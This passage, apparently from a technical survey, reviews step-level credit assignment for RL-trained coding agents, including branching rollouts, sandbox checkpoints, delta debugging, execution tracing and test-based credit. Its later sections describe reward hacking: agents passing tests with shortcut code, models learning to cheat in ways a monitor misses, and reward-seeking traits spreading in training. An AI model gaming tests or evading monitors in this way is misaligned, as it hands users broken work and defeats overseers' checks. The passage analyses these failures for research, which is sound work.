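Discarding negative estimates introduces a bias. Suppose a segment has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time both before and after it. The difference between the two samples of eight is zero on average, but the trainer keeps only the positive differences, so the useless segment receives an average credit of about +0.10.

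The paper tested ProVer on household tasks, simulated shopping and question answering, not on code. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4% with ProVer and 60.1% with GRPO. GRPO averaged 59.8% when given enough extra attempts to match ProVer's continuations. ProVer averaged 59.7% when segments were chosen at random instead of by the judge, so the gain depended on testing the right segments. However, random segments also passed the test less often (19.5% on question answering, compared with 62.5% for the judge's), so they added less credit in total.

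Using a judge's scores directly as credit, without running continuations, gave an average of 62.3%. Checking the judge's scores therefore added about two points, although the averages come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. A stronger judge did not produce a better agent. With these checks, ProVer generated only 2% to 17% more text than GRPO, because it tested one segment in one attempt per eligible task.

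### Growing a tree of attempts

Replay and ProVer discard their branches after scoring them. A trainer can instead train on every branch, so that the attempts at a task form a tree. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, run one attempt to the end, save the sandbox at the steps where the agent was most uncertain, and start several new continuations from each. The credit for an action at a branching point is its return minus the average return of the other continuations from the same state:

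Âₖ = Gₖ − (1/(K−1)) Σ Gⱼ, summed over the other continuations j ≠ k

Here K is the number of continuations, including the original, and Gₖ is the return of the k-th. The original action can come up again by chance, so this estimate averages to the ordinary advantage. It has lower variance than the same comparison between K attempts from the start of the task. The reduction is K/(K−1) · Var(V(sₜ)), the noise from some attempts reaching better states than others before the branch.

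On SWE-bench Verified, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 29.8% with this method, 25.1% with VinePPO and 24.0% with GRPO. Results also depended on where the method branched. In simulated shopping, branching at the most uncertain steps gave 67.8%, while branching at the least uncertain steps gave 60.8%, slightly below GRPO.

The method also passes a discounted share of each branch's credit back to the steps before it. The credits of continuations from one state average to zero however good that state is, so the share passed back carries no information, on average, about the steps that led there. Yet success rates fell by about two points when He and colleagues did not pass credit back, which their theory does not explain.

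Trees are easier to grow when the agent's actions don't change its environment. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained agents that answer questions with a search engine. Searching doesn't alter the documents, so they could resume an attempt just by feeding its text back to the model. A new branch starts halfway through on average and takes about half as much work as a full attempt, so the same budget yielded around 1.5 times as many attempts. Their method, Tree-GRPO, compares each return with others in the same tree and with those in all trees for the task, then adds the two results. *TreeAdv* (2026) also uses a tree, but gives each shared stretch of text a combined credit from all the complete attempts that contain it.

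### Saving the whole machine

A coding agent can resume from an earlier step only if the state of its machine matches what the agent remembers. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why restoring the files alone, as Git does, can fail. A program that is still running may hold the contents of files that no longer exist. Restoring only the program leaves it with files from a later step.

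A trainer can restore a repository without saving running programs by starting again and repeating every earlier action, but this took 14.2 seconds per restoration in the DeltaBox tests. Two existing systems that save whole virtual machines took about a second to save and half a second to restore. Most of that work is unnecessary, because an average step changed only 12% of the program memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox therefore records only the changes. It freezes the current layer of files, adds a new writable layer on top, and keeps a frozen copy of the running program that it can duplicate. Saving takes 10.8 milliseconds and happens while the model generates its next action. Restoring takes 1.9 milliseconds.

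Speed matters because the time spent on branching can cancel its benefit. For every 64 attempts, replay added 71 seconds of processing, about half of it for saving and restoring sandboxes. When Li and colleagues simulated slower branching in their 48-hour runs, doubling the time for saving, restoring and replaying lowered the score from 36.2% to 34.8%, and quadrupling it lowered the score to 33.2%, just below GRPO. The method of He and colleagues used fewer checkpoints, and each took 1.9 seconds, which is short compared with attempts that lasted about three minutes.

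Liu and colleagues save the machine's state after every turn without having to save its memory. Each attempt runs in its own small virtual machine, every command has to finish before the turn ends, and background processes are forbidden, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on the disk or in the conversation. After each turn, the system stores only the disk blocks that changed, which keeps checkpoints small even when the repository is large. To resume, it starts a new machine from the saved disk and gives the model the matching conversation. Each branch writes to its own layer, so it can't affect the others. The drawback is that an agent can't leave a web server running in one turn and test it in the next.

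No checkpoint covers what happens outside the machine. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system for agents that use graphical interfaces. The system saves even a browser's memory, but it has to close network connections when it restores a state. It compares screens and task scores before and after restoring, but these checks cannot prove that the restored copy will behave identically to the original when outside services are involved.

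Suppose an agent publishes version 2.0 of a package, and the trainer then restores the agent's machine to test a different action. The package registry still has version 2.0, so the new branch may fail because the version number is taken. The trainer would then credit the original action with an advantage it didn't have. Running more branches would not help, because the version number would be taken in all of them. Random errors are less harmful. When Li and colleagues replaced the output of 10% of replayed steps with output from another run, replay still scored 34.8%, compared with 33.4% for GRPO.

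### Repairing failed attempts

SPROUT uses its checkpoints mainly to turn failures into successes. When an attempt fails, the model that made it reads the record and the verifier's report, including which tests failed. It picks a turn to return to and writes a replacement with brief reasoning and real commands. The system restores the machine, runs the commands and lets the agent continue without further help. The new turn must not mention the hidden tests, so that it reads like something the agent could have thought of itself.

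In training, each task gets two attempts from the start and three branches from each attempt. If either attempt succeeds, the branches continue without guidance, and all eight returns go into the usual GRPO calculation. If both fail, the branches get guidance, and a successful branch gets a credit of 1 while a failed one gets 0. For each attempt, the steps that the first successful branch inherited also get a credit of 1.

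In the date-parsing task, the model might return to the state after step 5 and run the full test suite instead of making the needless edit. If this is the only one of the six branches to succeed, the eight returns average 0.125, and each original attempt gets −0.38 after division by the standard deviation. Steps 1 to 5 get −0.38 from the failed attempt and +1 from the branch that inherited them, totalling +0.62 before the adjustment for length. The needless edit gets only the −0.38. SPROUT therefore rewards the correct edit and penalises the needless one without estimating the advantage of either. The returns could not give a fair estimate, because the model wrote the new turn using a test report that the original agent never saw.

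Liu and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B with SPROUT and with GRPO on the same tasks:

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Before training | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 51 | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE (long engineering tasks) | 113 | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

Each update also took 2.3 hours instead of 3.8, because branches reuse the work done before them. The benchmarks are small, and the lead over GRPO is five tasks on SWE-bench Pro, though it is 22 on Terminal-Bench.

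Restoring the machine probably explains only part of this lead. Liu and colleagues tested the search procedure without training, using the model GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE. A first attempt solved about 46% of the tasks, and the full procedure raised this to 85.8%. Resuming from the chosen checkpoints without a suggested turn solved only 49.6%, while four fresh attempts solved 68.1%. An agent that returns to the same state with the same knowledge probably tends to repeat its mistake. Showing the model only that the attempt had failed, without the test report, gave 53.1%.

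Feedback between branches also helped. Choosing eight branches at once solved 76.1% of the tasks, while choosing up to eight one at a time, each after seeing how the last one failed, solved 91.2% and used fewer tokens. GRPO received none of this diagnostic information in the training comparison, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the checkpoints from the benefit of knowing which tests failed.

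## Finding the cause of a failure from program execution

Programmers often find the cause of a failure by changing the program and running it again. This works best when the same code always gives the same result. In a repository, a trainer can use this method to find the step that broke a test without having the agent take any more actions.

### Bisection and delta debugging

Suppose a test passes in an old version of a project and fails 1,024 commits (recorded changes to the code) later. The `git bisect` command in the version-control program Git uses binary search to find the commit that caused the failure. The programmer tests the version halfway along. If the test fails, the cause is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. Each test halves the number of candidates, so ten tests reduce 1,024 commits to one.

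The search relies on every verdict being right, because a wrong one discards the half that contains the cause. If each verdict were wrong 10% of the time, all ten would be right in only 35% of searches.

A trainer could bisect the failed repair in the same way, using the test that passed at the start and failed at the end. Three runs of that test are enough to identify step 6 among the eight steps. The result of the whole suite would not work, since the suite fails both at the start, because of the original bug, and at the end, because of the needless edit.

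Bisection needs changes that come in a known order. Delta debugging does not. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, define a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred. They argue that analysing the original run can rule out a cause, but only a test without the suspected event can prove one. Their algorithm starts from a working version and a set of changes that together make it fail:

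1. Split the changes into two halves, apply each half alone to the working version and run the test. If a half fails, continue with that half.
2. If neither fails, split the changes into smaller parts. Test each part alone, and test all the changes without it.
3. Stop when removing any single remaining change makes the failure disappear.

For n changes, this takes about log₂ n tests in the best case and n² + 3n in the worst. Many combinations of changes don't compile, so testing them is inconclusive. Cleve and Zeller divided a 178,000-line update to a debugger into 8,721 pieces. The algorithm needed 470 tests to find the one piece that caused the failure, or 97 when it kept changes to the same function together. In another case, closer to an agent's trajectory, it reduced 95 user actions that crashed a web browser to 3 in 39 runs.

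Delta debugging can assign a different credit than sampled continuations do. If the trainer undoes only step 6 in the final repository, the suite passes. This single run shows that the needless edit turned a success into a failure, which suggests a credit of −1. The edit's advantage is only −0.60, because an agent that makes this edit sometimes repairs the damage, and an agent that avoids it sometimes fails anyway. Undoing a change measures its effect on one trajectory without sampling noise, but the policy gradient requires the average effect over everything the agent might do next.

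### Comparing a program with a correct one

Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, look for the cause inside a single run of a program. Their method, EGCA, trains a model to write short programs, and it requires a correct reference solution to each problem. When a program runs but fails a test, EGCA runs it and the reference on the failing input and records the values of the variables at matching points. The earliest difference is at

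k* = min { k : Sₖ ≠ S′ₖ }

where Sₖ is the state of the model's program at point k and S′ₖ is the state of the reference. If A is the program's GRPO advantage and T* is the set of tokens that produced the code at k*, each token gets

aₜ = A / |T*| if t is in T*, and 0 otherwise

The total stays the same as if every token had an equal share.

In one example, the task is to find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. The model's program compares two numbers with ≥ where it should use >, so for the list 1, 3, 3, 5 it returns 4 instead of 3. This program and a correct one that uses > behave identically until they compare the first 3 with the second, so the whole penalty falls on the code that makes this comparison.

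About 35% of the programs in training ran to completion and failed in this way. For the 8% with syntax or runtime errors, the error message gave the location. The rest received uniform credit because they were correct (45%) or their structure differed too much from the reference (12%).

Kumar and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model with 16 programs per problem and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. EGCA took 18% more time than GRPO. They also tried putting the credit elsewhere:

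| Where the credit goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest difference (EGCA) | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Last difference | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| Random point in the execution | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| All tokens equally (GRPO) | 79.0% | 67.4% |

The random version resembles the shuffled control that Zhou and colleagues proposed, and here choosing the right place did help. The random version is also a fairer comparison than GRPO, because EGCA's prompts include hints about the structure of the reference solution and the GRPO baseline's prompts did not. The differences are small, though. EGCA's lead of 3.1 points over GRPO on HumanEval amounts to about five of the benchmark's 164 problems.

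Two programs can store different values for harmless reasons, so execution alone does not locate the error. A language model compares the two traces to find the first meaningful difference. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model replaced the 7-billion-parameter one in this role, EGCA scored 78.9% and 66.1%, slightly below GRPO.

The formula can wrongly give faulty tokens a positive advantage. The reward is the share of tests passed, so a faulty program can score above its group's average. If it passes 90% of its tests and the group averages 50%, its advantage is +0.4, and the formula as written assigns all of that to the faulty tokens.

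The comparison requires both programs to run deterministically, since random numbers could make two correct programs differ immediately. The programs must also have a similar structure. A repository task usually comes with an official patch that can serve as the reference, but an agent's patch may solve the problem in different files. Kumar and colleagues leave programs that span several files to future work.

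### Testing after every edit

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou et al., 2026) needs only the tests and a list of relevant files, which can come from the official patch. Each attempt has a "shadow" sandbox that starts from the same state as the agent's own. Whenever the agent changes the repository, the shadow sandbox repeats the change and runs the verifier's tests while the agent carries on. An edit gets credit for the change it makes in the test results.

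Let p be the share of initially failing tests that now pass, and b the share of initially passing tests that now fail. The test score is

Φ_test = p − 0.1 · [b > 0] − 0.5 · b

where [b > 0] is 1 if any test has broken and 0 otherwise. A separate navigation score, Φ_nav, covers steps that change no file. Each relevant file counts 0.2 once its path has appeared in a search result and 1 once the agent has seen its contents, and Φ_nav is the average over the relevant files. The direct credit for a step is the change in the weighted sum:

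Φ = 0.05 · Φ_nav + 0.2 · Φ_test

rₜ = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

Earlier steps also receive a share of later changes, because a correct edit usually depends on the search that preceded it:

Cₜ = rₜ + 0.2 · Σ 0.9^(u−t) rᵤ, summed over later steps u

The trainer adds Cₜ to the credit for the whole attempt, along with a penalty for badly formatted tool calls. Suppose that the date-parsing task has one relevant file, one failing test to fix and 100 tests that should keep passing, and that the needless edit breaks one of the 100. Two of eight attempts succeed, so with the other seven attempts as the baseline, the failed repair gets −0.286:

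| Step | Action | Direct credit | With share of later changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the issue | 0 | +0.032 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Searches | +0.010 | +0.044 | −0.24 |
| 3 | Opens the right file | +0.040 | +0.069 | −0.22 |
| 4 | Runs the failing test | 0 | +0.033 | −0.25 |
| 5 | Makes the correct edit | +0.200 | +0.196 | −0.09 |
| 6 | Makes the needless edit | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.31 |
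| 7 | Reruns only the first test | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 8 | Submits | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |

The correct edit now gets the highest credit, and the needless edit, which caused the failure, gets the lowest. But the needless edit gets barely more blame than submitting the work, because breaking one test in 100 lowers the reward about a tenth as much as fixing the bug raises it.

Cui and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs. They adapted GiGPO and GraphGPO to repositories by treating two states as the same when they had equal numbers of passing tests and the agent had found and read the same relevant files. The steps in the table are for SWE-bench Verified:

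| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| GiGPO | 58.4% | 34.7% | 93.5 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9% | 35.1% | 91.4 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117.3 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

GiGPO hardly improved on GRPO here, although it did much better than GRPO on household tasks. Without the test and navigation scores, SWE-MILE fell to 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified, so these two scores account for most of its lead. Removing only the test score gave 60.7%, and removing only the navigation score gave 62.0%. The table gives each method's best result among the checkpoints evaluated during training, so all the results are somewhat optimistic. The experiments included no control that moved the credit to other steps.

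Testing lengthened an attempt by only 2.07 seconds on average. An average attempt had 47 steps, and only about four of them led to a test run in the shadow sandbox. Repeating the edits and running the tests took about nine seconds each time, but nearly all of this overlapped with the agent's own work. On NL2Repo-Bench, a 35-billion-parameter model that wrote whole repositories from a specification scored 33.1 with the method, compared with 28.0 with GRPO. Test runs took longer in this setting, at about five minutes each during training.

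SWE-MILE depends on determinism more directly than branching does. It copies the agent's state by repeating the agent's edits, so the edits must have the same effect both times. Cui and colleagues expect that websites and graphical interfaces would need saved states or checks on the replay. If a flaky test's result changes by chance, the trainer credits or blames the edit just before it for the change.

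*MURPHY* (2025) uses test results to credit failed programs that led to a later fix. The model writes eight programs for a problem, then sees the error messages from each failed program and writes eight revisions of it. A failed program's reward is either the best reward among itself and its revisions, or the average of its own reward and the mean reward of its revisions. MURPHY scored up to 6.2 points higher than the best competing method when models had three tries at a problem. Taking the best reward worked better than averaging, by 10 points in one case, but it can credit a failed program for a lucky revision. If each revision had a 20% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 83% of the time, and the failed program would get full credit even if its error messages hadn't helped.

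### Planted bugs

When trainers break working code on purpose, they already know the cause of the failure. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made 50,137 repair tasks from 128 Python projects this way. They had a language model rewrite functions badly, altered code automatically (by deleting a condition, for example), reversed old improvements and combined several bugs in one task. They kept a bug only if it broke a test that had passed before, as about half of the candidates did.

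Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one 32-billion-parameter model both to plant bugs and to repair them. If a bug spans several files, a check restores one file at a time to its correct version. Each restoration must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that the file contributes to the bug. The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and it kept scoring higher than a version trained on issues and tests written or selected by people. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, and training on those gave the worst results. Training on bugs made by removing large pieces of code and reversing past changes worked better.

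Neither project used the known cause to credit individual steps. Yang and colleagues trained a model to imitate 5,016 successful attempts, and Wei and colleagues gave each repair attempt a single reward of +1 or −1. Knowing where the bug is would help a trainer recognise a useful search, much as the list of relevant files does in SWE-MILE. But it would not explain why an agent failed to fix the bug, because that failure comes from a later mistake by the agent, which nobody planted.

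A researcher who wants a failure with a known cause has to plant the mistake in the agent's attempt. *AgenTracer* (2025) takes a successful attempt, corrupts one step and keeps the result if the attempt now fails, so the corrupted step is the cause by construction. Such examples can be used to test how well a language model finds causes from a transcript. In *VERSE* (2026), a model examined 90 attempts from which the researchers had deleted the decisive edit. It recognised the type of mistake in 96.7% of cases but named the exact step in only 4.4%. In most cases it named the step just after the gap, and it was within one step of the right place 87.8% of the time. Training that penalised only the named step would therefore usually penalise a neighbouring action.

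### Causes that are hard to isolate

Suppose an agent makes two bad edits, and each alone would break the same test. Undoing either one leaves the test failing, so neither is a cause by Cleve and Zeller's definition. Delta debugging would identify only one of them, whichever it tested first. Wei and colleagues' check would reject a planted bug of this kind if the two faults were in different files. SWE-MILE would penalize only the first edit, since the second changes no test result. Even if the edits broke different tests out of 100, the first would get −0.021 and the second −0.001, because SWE-MILE applies its fixed penalty for breaking any test only once.

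Blaming mainly the first of two bad edits is partly justified, because once the attempt is bound to fail, the second does little further harm and its advantage in that state is close to zero. The second edit will get the full blame in attempts where it is the only mistake, provided the trainer samples such attempts. Labels can also be misleading when an attempt contains several faults. *Aegis* (2025) plants several errors in one attempt and labels all of them as causes, though one might have been enough to make it fail.

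The opposite problem arises when an edit helps only in combination with a later one. For example, an agent might rename a function in one file, which breaks 30 of 100 tests, and then update the code that calls it, which makes those tests pass again and fixes the original bug. SWE-MILE would give the second edit +0.25. The first would get −0.05 directly and +0.045 as its share of the later improvement, for a total of −0.005, even though the fix needed both edits. Estimating credit from sampled continuations would be fairer to the first edit, because an agent that has started a rename usually finishes it, so breaking the tests need not lower its chance of success.

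A step that only reads a file leaves nothing to undo and changes no test result. The navigation score in SWE-MILE credits such steps by a fixed rule instead of measuring their effect. The agent gets full credit for opening a file from the official patch, even if it misunderstands the file, but no direct credit for reading documentation that explains the bug. *DeRL-SWE* has the model name the places to edit, samples several repairs from that choice and rewards the choice by their success rate. This measures whether the search was useful but requires additional sampling.

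Missing code poses a similar problem, because a trainer cannot blame a line the agent never wrote. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models to write interactive web pages and, for this reason, traces only the actions that worked. It records which functions ran when a button worked correctly and adjusts the credit assigned to their code.

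The cause can also lie in the agent's reasoning. Suppose the issue mentions the date 03/04, meaning March 4, and the agent reads it as April 3. Several steps later it writes code that puts the day first, and a test fails. An execution trace leads to the line that assigns the day, and undoing the edit confirms that this line broke the test. But the line correctly implements what the agent believed. Penalising it makes the agent less likely to write that line after the same misreading. This could teach the agent to write code that contradicts its reasoning, without correcting the misreading.

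Restoring the repository to just before the edit would not reveal the error either, because the agent's notes would still contain the misreading and most alternative edits would fail too. The trainer would have to branch from before the misreading, which it would seldom do under a rule that favours edits over reading steps.

People also find such cases difficult. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that introduces the mistake responsible for the failure. Here, that step is the misreading. The paper notes that locating the decisive error takes expensive expert work. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators could mark several steps as contributing to one failure. When either faulty reasoning or an uninformative tool result could explain a failure, they discussed it until they agreed.

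## When a passing test rewards the wrong behaviour

The methods described so far treat a passing test suite as success. In a restorable repository, a trainer can often establish which edit made a test pass, but running the same test again can't show whether that edit solved the problem.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The score of a finished patch x has three parts:

score = c(x) + b(x) + ε

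Here c(x) is 1 if the patch solves the problem and 0 if it doesn't. The systematic error b(x) is the average score over many runs minus c(x), and ε is the part of the score that varies from run to run, as with a flaky test. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance of ε by n but does not change b(x). If a wrong patch always passes, b(x) is 1 and ε is 0, however many times the test is run.

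Suppose that at step 5 of the date-parsing task the agent occasionally takes a shortcut: it writes code that returns the expected answer for the one date in the failing test and leaves the bug in place. With invented numbers that keep the 45% chance of passing before this step, the edits compare as follows:

| Edit at step 5 | How often the agent makes it | Chance of passing | Advantage measured by the tests | Chance of a real fix | True advantage |
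|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit | 50% | 80% | +0.35 | 80% | +0.37 |
| Shortcut | 2% | 100% | +0.55 | 0% | −0.43 |
| Other edits | 48% | 6.25% | −0.39 | 6.25% | −0.37 |

The shortcut gets the highest measured advantage of all. Restoring the repository and running ten thousand continuations would only confirm the +0.55.

Determinism makes this worse because a shortcut that passes the tests once will pass them every time, while the correct edit passes only 80% of the time. If a trainer repeatedly has the model imitate its own passing attempts, the odds of the shortcut against the correct edit therefore grow by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 per round. They start at 1 to 25, and the shortcut becomes more common than the correct edit in the fifteenth round. If the agent learned not to spoil its correct edits later, both edits would always pass and the odds would stop growing, but the test results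 would still not reduce them.

If the verifier instead picked one of 20 dates at random for each run, the shortcut would pass 5% of the time and its measured advantage would fall to −0.38. The shortcut would always fail a fixed suite that checked all 20 dates, so the benefit comes from checking more of the required behaviour. Random failures that affected every patch equally would still leave the shortcut ahead.

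The risk of reinforcing a shortcut is greatest on tasks that are too hard for the agent. If seven honest attempts fail and one shortcut passes, GRPO assigns an advantage of +0.875 to the shortcut and −0.125 to every step of the honest attempts.

### How often passing patches are wrong

SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified run only the test files that the task's official test changes touched, not the project's whole test suite, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). Under that rule, the failed repair would have scored 1 if the test broken at step 6 was in another file. In a real case from the mathematics library SymPy, an agent's patch passed even though it didn't raise an error that the official patch correctly raised.

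Several audits have written extra tests to measure how often wrong patches pass. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and its extra tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks (15.7%). That rate doesn't apply to the benchmark's other tasks. A later project, SWE-ABS, wrote plausible but wrong patches and then tests that reject them. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), these tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

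*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a higher figure for SWE-bench Verified. For each patch that passed all of the benchmark's own tests, an adversarial auditor tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the official patch would pass. It succeeded for 26.8% of these patches. Some of them may be acceptable, because two programs can differ on an input for which the issue doesn't specify the behaviour. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that comparison with reference code can reject valid alternatives, and recommend judging separately what the task requires.

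Tests can also reject correct patches. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a corrected version of a harder benchmark, collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems, out of 731, and revised 102. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* attributes 75 of those revisions to tests that were too narrow, for example by requiring a particular string or ordering that the task never specified. In training, such a test would reward guessing. If eight correct patches differ only in the wording of an error message and one happens to match the test, that one gets +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125.

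These audits graded benchmark submissions, so they don't measure how often training rewards a wrong patch. The rate could be higher in training, which searches for whatever passes. Wu and colleagues cite Long and Rinard's analysis of two older repair programs, whose search spaces contained orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed the tests than correct ones. Enlarging the search space made those programs find fewer correct repairs when they stopped at an early passing patch. The ratio may be very different for language models, which start out strongly biased towards sensible code, but sampling more patches still raises the chance of finding one that exploits a gap in the tests.

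A formal specification can close some of these gaps because it states the required behaviour mathematically, which allows a proof to cover every possible input, including those that no test tries. *SWE-Proof* found that a structured but informal specification gave none of this improvement. A proof only shows that the code meets the specification, so an omitted requirement would remain a systematic error.

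### Models that learn to exploit the score

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four training games, each with a deliberate flaw: rules that applied only in some contexts, a proxy for the real goal, rewards the model could tamper with, or grading by the model itself. Models trained by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the flaws without being instructed to. None of the games involved software repair, but a test suite is also a proxy for the real goal.

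Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how current AI systems routinely write code tailored to particular test cases or play down problems in their work to score well. This is commonly called reward hacking.

A monitor can read each attempt and penalise cheating, but it too makes systematic errors. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the penalty can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that works well early in training may therefore catch little cheating by the end.

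### Habits that accompany success

Training can also spread behaviour that nobody meant to reward and that doesn't raise the score. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team verified it empirically across different training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

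Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, approach the question separately, through an equation that Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, such as its length, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait level before the update is E[s]. Afterwards it is E[ω(s + Δs)], where Δs is any change in the trait score of the same output. Since ω averages 1, the difference is

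ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is the selection term. A trait spreads if the outputs that contain it become more probable. The other term, transmission, is zero for any trait that can be read from the output, because a given answer has the same length whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission can matter for a trait measured inside the network, where an update may change how the model represents the same text.

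For example, suppose the agent plans first in half of its attempts, and passes 40% of the time with a plan and 10% without. It also ends with a long summary in 80% of the planned attempts and 20% of the others, but the summary doesn't affect the result. Summaries appear in 50% of all attempts but in 68% of those that pass, because 80% of the passing attempts were planned. One round of imitating the passing attempts therefore raises the rate of summaries by 18 percentage points, which matches the covariance of 0.18.

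More accurate credit would not prevent this. If the trainer credited only the planning step and raised planning to the same 80%, the summaries would still rise to 68%, because the model tends to write them after it has planned.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded only an answer's quality and controlled how strongly an irrelevant trait correlated with it. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

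They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, an answer suggested by another person, which was correct in 10% to 90% of cases depending on the training run. The model earned a reward only for the correct answer. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint on a fixed set of 512 test questions. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change. This match tests the sampling more than it tests a theory of causes, because the equation holds for any update and needs the probabilities from before and after it.

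The answer key in this experiment had no errors. A hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so following it raises the expected reward of a model that can't do the sum. Even an exact advantage would favour following the hint until the model learned enough arithmetic to do better without it.

A habit that earns reward in one kind of task is reinforced mainly in that kind of task, while reasoning about what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every kind. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model, in which sufficiently varied training made such reasoning dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

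Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the model o3 from successive stages of training and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the failed replication limits how far the o3 result generalises but doesn't refute it.

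### What targeted credit would change

Targeted credit would mostly make the model learn the shortcut at step 5 faster. GRPO gives each step of a passing shortcut attempt +0.75, compared with an average of +0.20 for attempts that reach the same state. The difference of +0.55 equals the measured advantage, so both kinds of credit favour the shortcut equally on average, but a precise estimate needs fewer attempts to detect that advantage. Replaying step 5 with a different edit would give the shortcut about +0.56 on average. SWE-MILE would give it a direct credit of +0.20 as soon as the failing test passed, the same as the correct edit gets.

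Showing the model the verifier's report could make this problem worse. SPROUT tells the model which hidden tests failed before it writes a new turn. This helps the model diagnose a real mistake, but it also helps the model tailor its code to those tests.

Targeted credit should help more with harmless steps that happen to appear in passing attempts. If a habit appears at random in half of all attempts and two of eight attempts pass, both passing attempts will contain it a quarter of the time. GRPO then rewards the habit, while an accurate step-level estimate gives it no credit. These accidental rewards average out over many tasks, though, and are a different problem from the summaries that follow a plan.

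Benchmark scores alone can't show whether a credit method reduces exploitation, because a wrong patch that passes counts as a success. Counterfactual Rollout Replay scored 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified, 5.3 points above GRPO. If stronger tests rejected 20% of each method's passing patches, as SWE-ABS found for other agents, replay would lose about 8 points and GRPO about 7, leaving a lead of roughly 4. The lead would disappear only if replay's patches failed the stronger tests considerably more often than GRPO's. Regrading both sets of patches with tests that neither method used in training would show whether they do.

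Hu and colleagues tested a different form of targeting, which controls where in the network the model stores what it learns. When a monitor detects cheating, their method, GRAFT, confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which it removes after training. This prevented reward hacking, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, and didn't test credit for individual steps. However, they suggest that an imperfect detector can be more useful for separating what a model learns than for setting its reward.

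## Random environments

A website can change between two visits, a tool can time out, and a simulated customer can give different answers to the same question. Such events make the return partly random, and methods that work in a code repository fail in different ways.

Suppose an agent has to cancel an order and refund the customer, and a random outage ruins 30% of attempts whatever the agent does. In a group of eight attempts, the agent makes the right calls every time, but outages ruin two. GRPO gives every step of the six successes +0.25 and every step of the two failures −0.75. These updates would cancel if the eight attempts were identical. In practice, their wording and the order of their calls differ, so the trainer reinforces whatever wording and order happened to occur in the attempts without an outage.

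Methods such as GiGPO, which compare actions taken from the same state, have a second problem because the same state seldom comes up twice. On the web, two agents that take the same actions may see different pages. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) points out that search engines shuffle their top results, recommendation systems add random suggestions, and a site may answer identical queries differently in different sessions. If each response has a 20% chance of differing between two attempts, only about 11% of pairs of attempts still match after ten identical actions.

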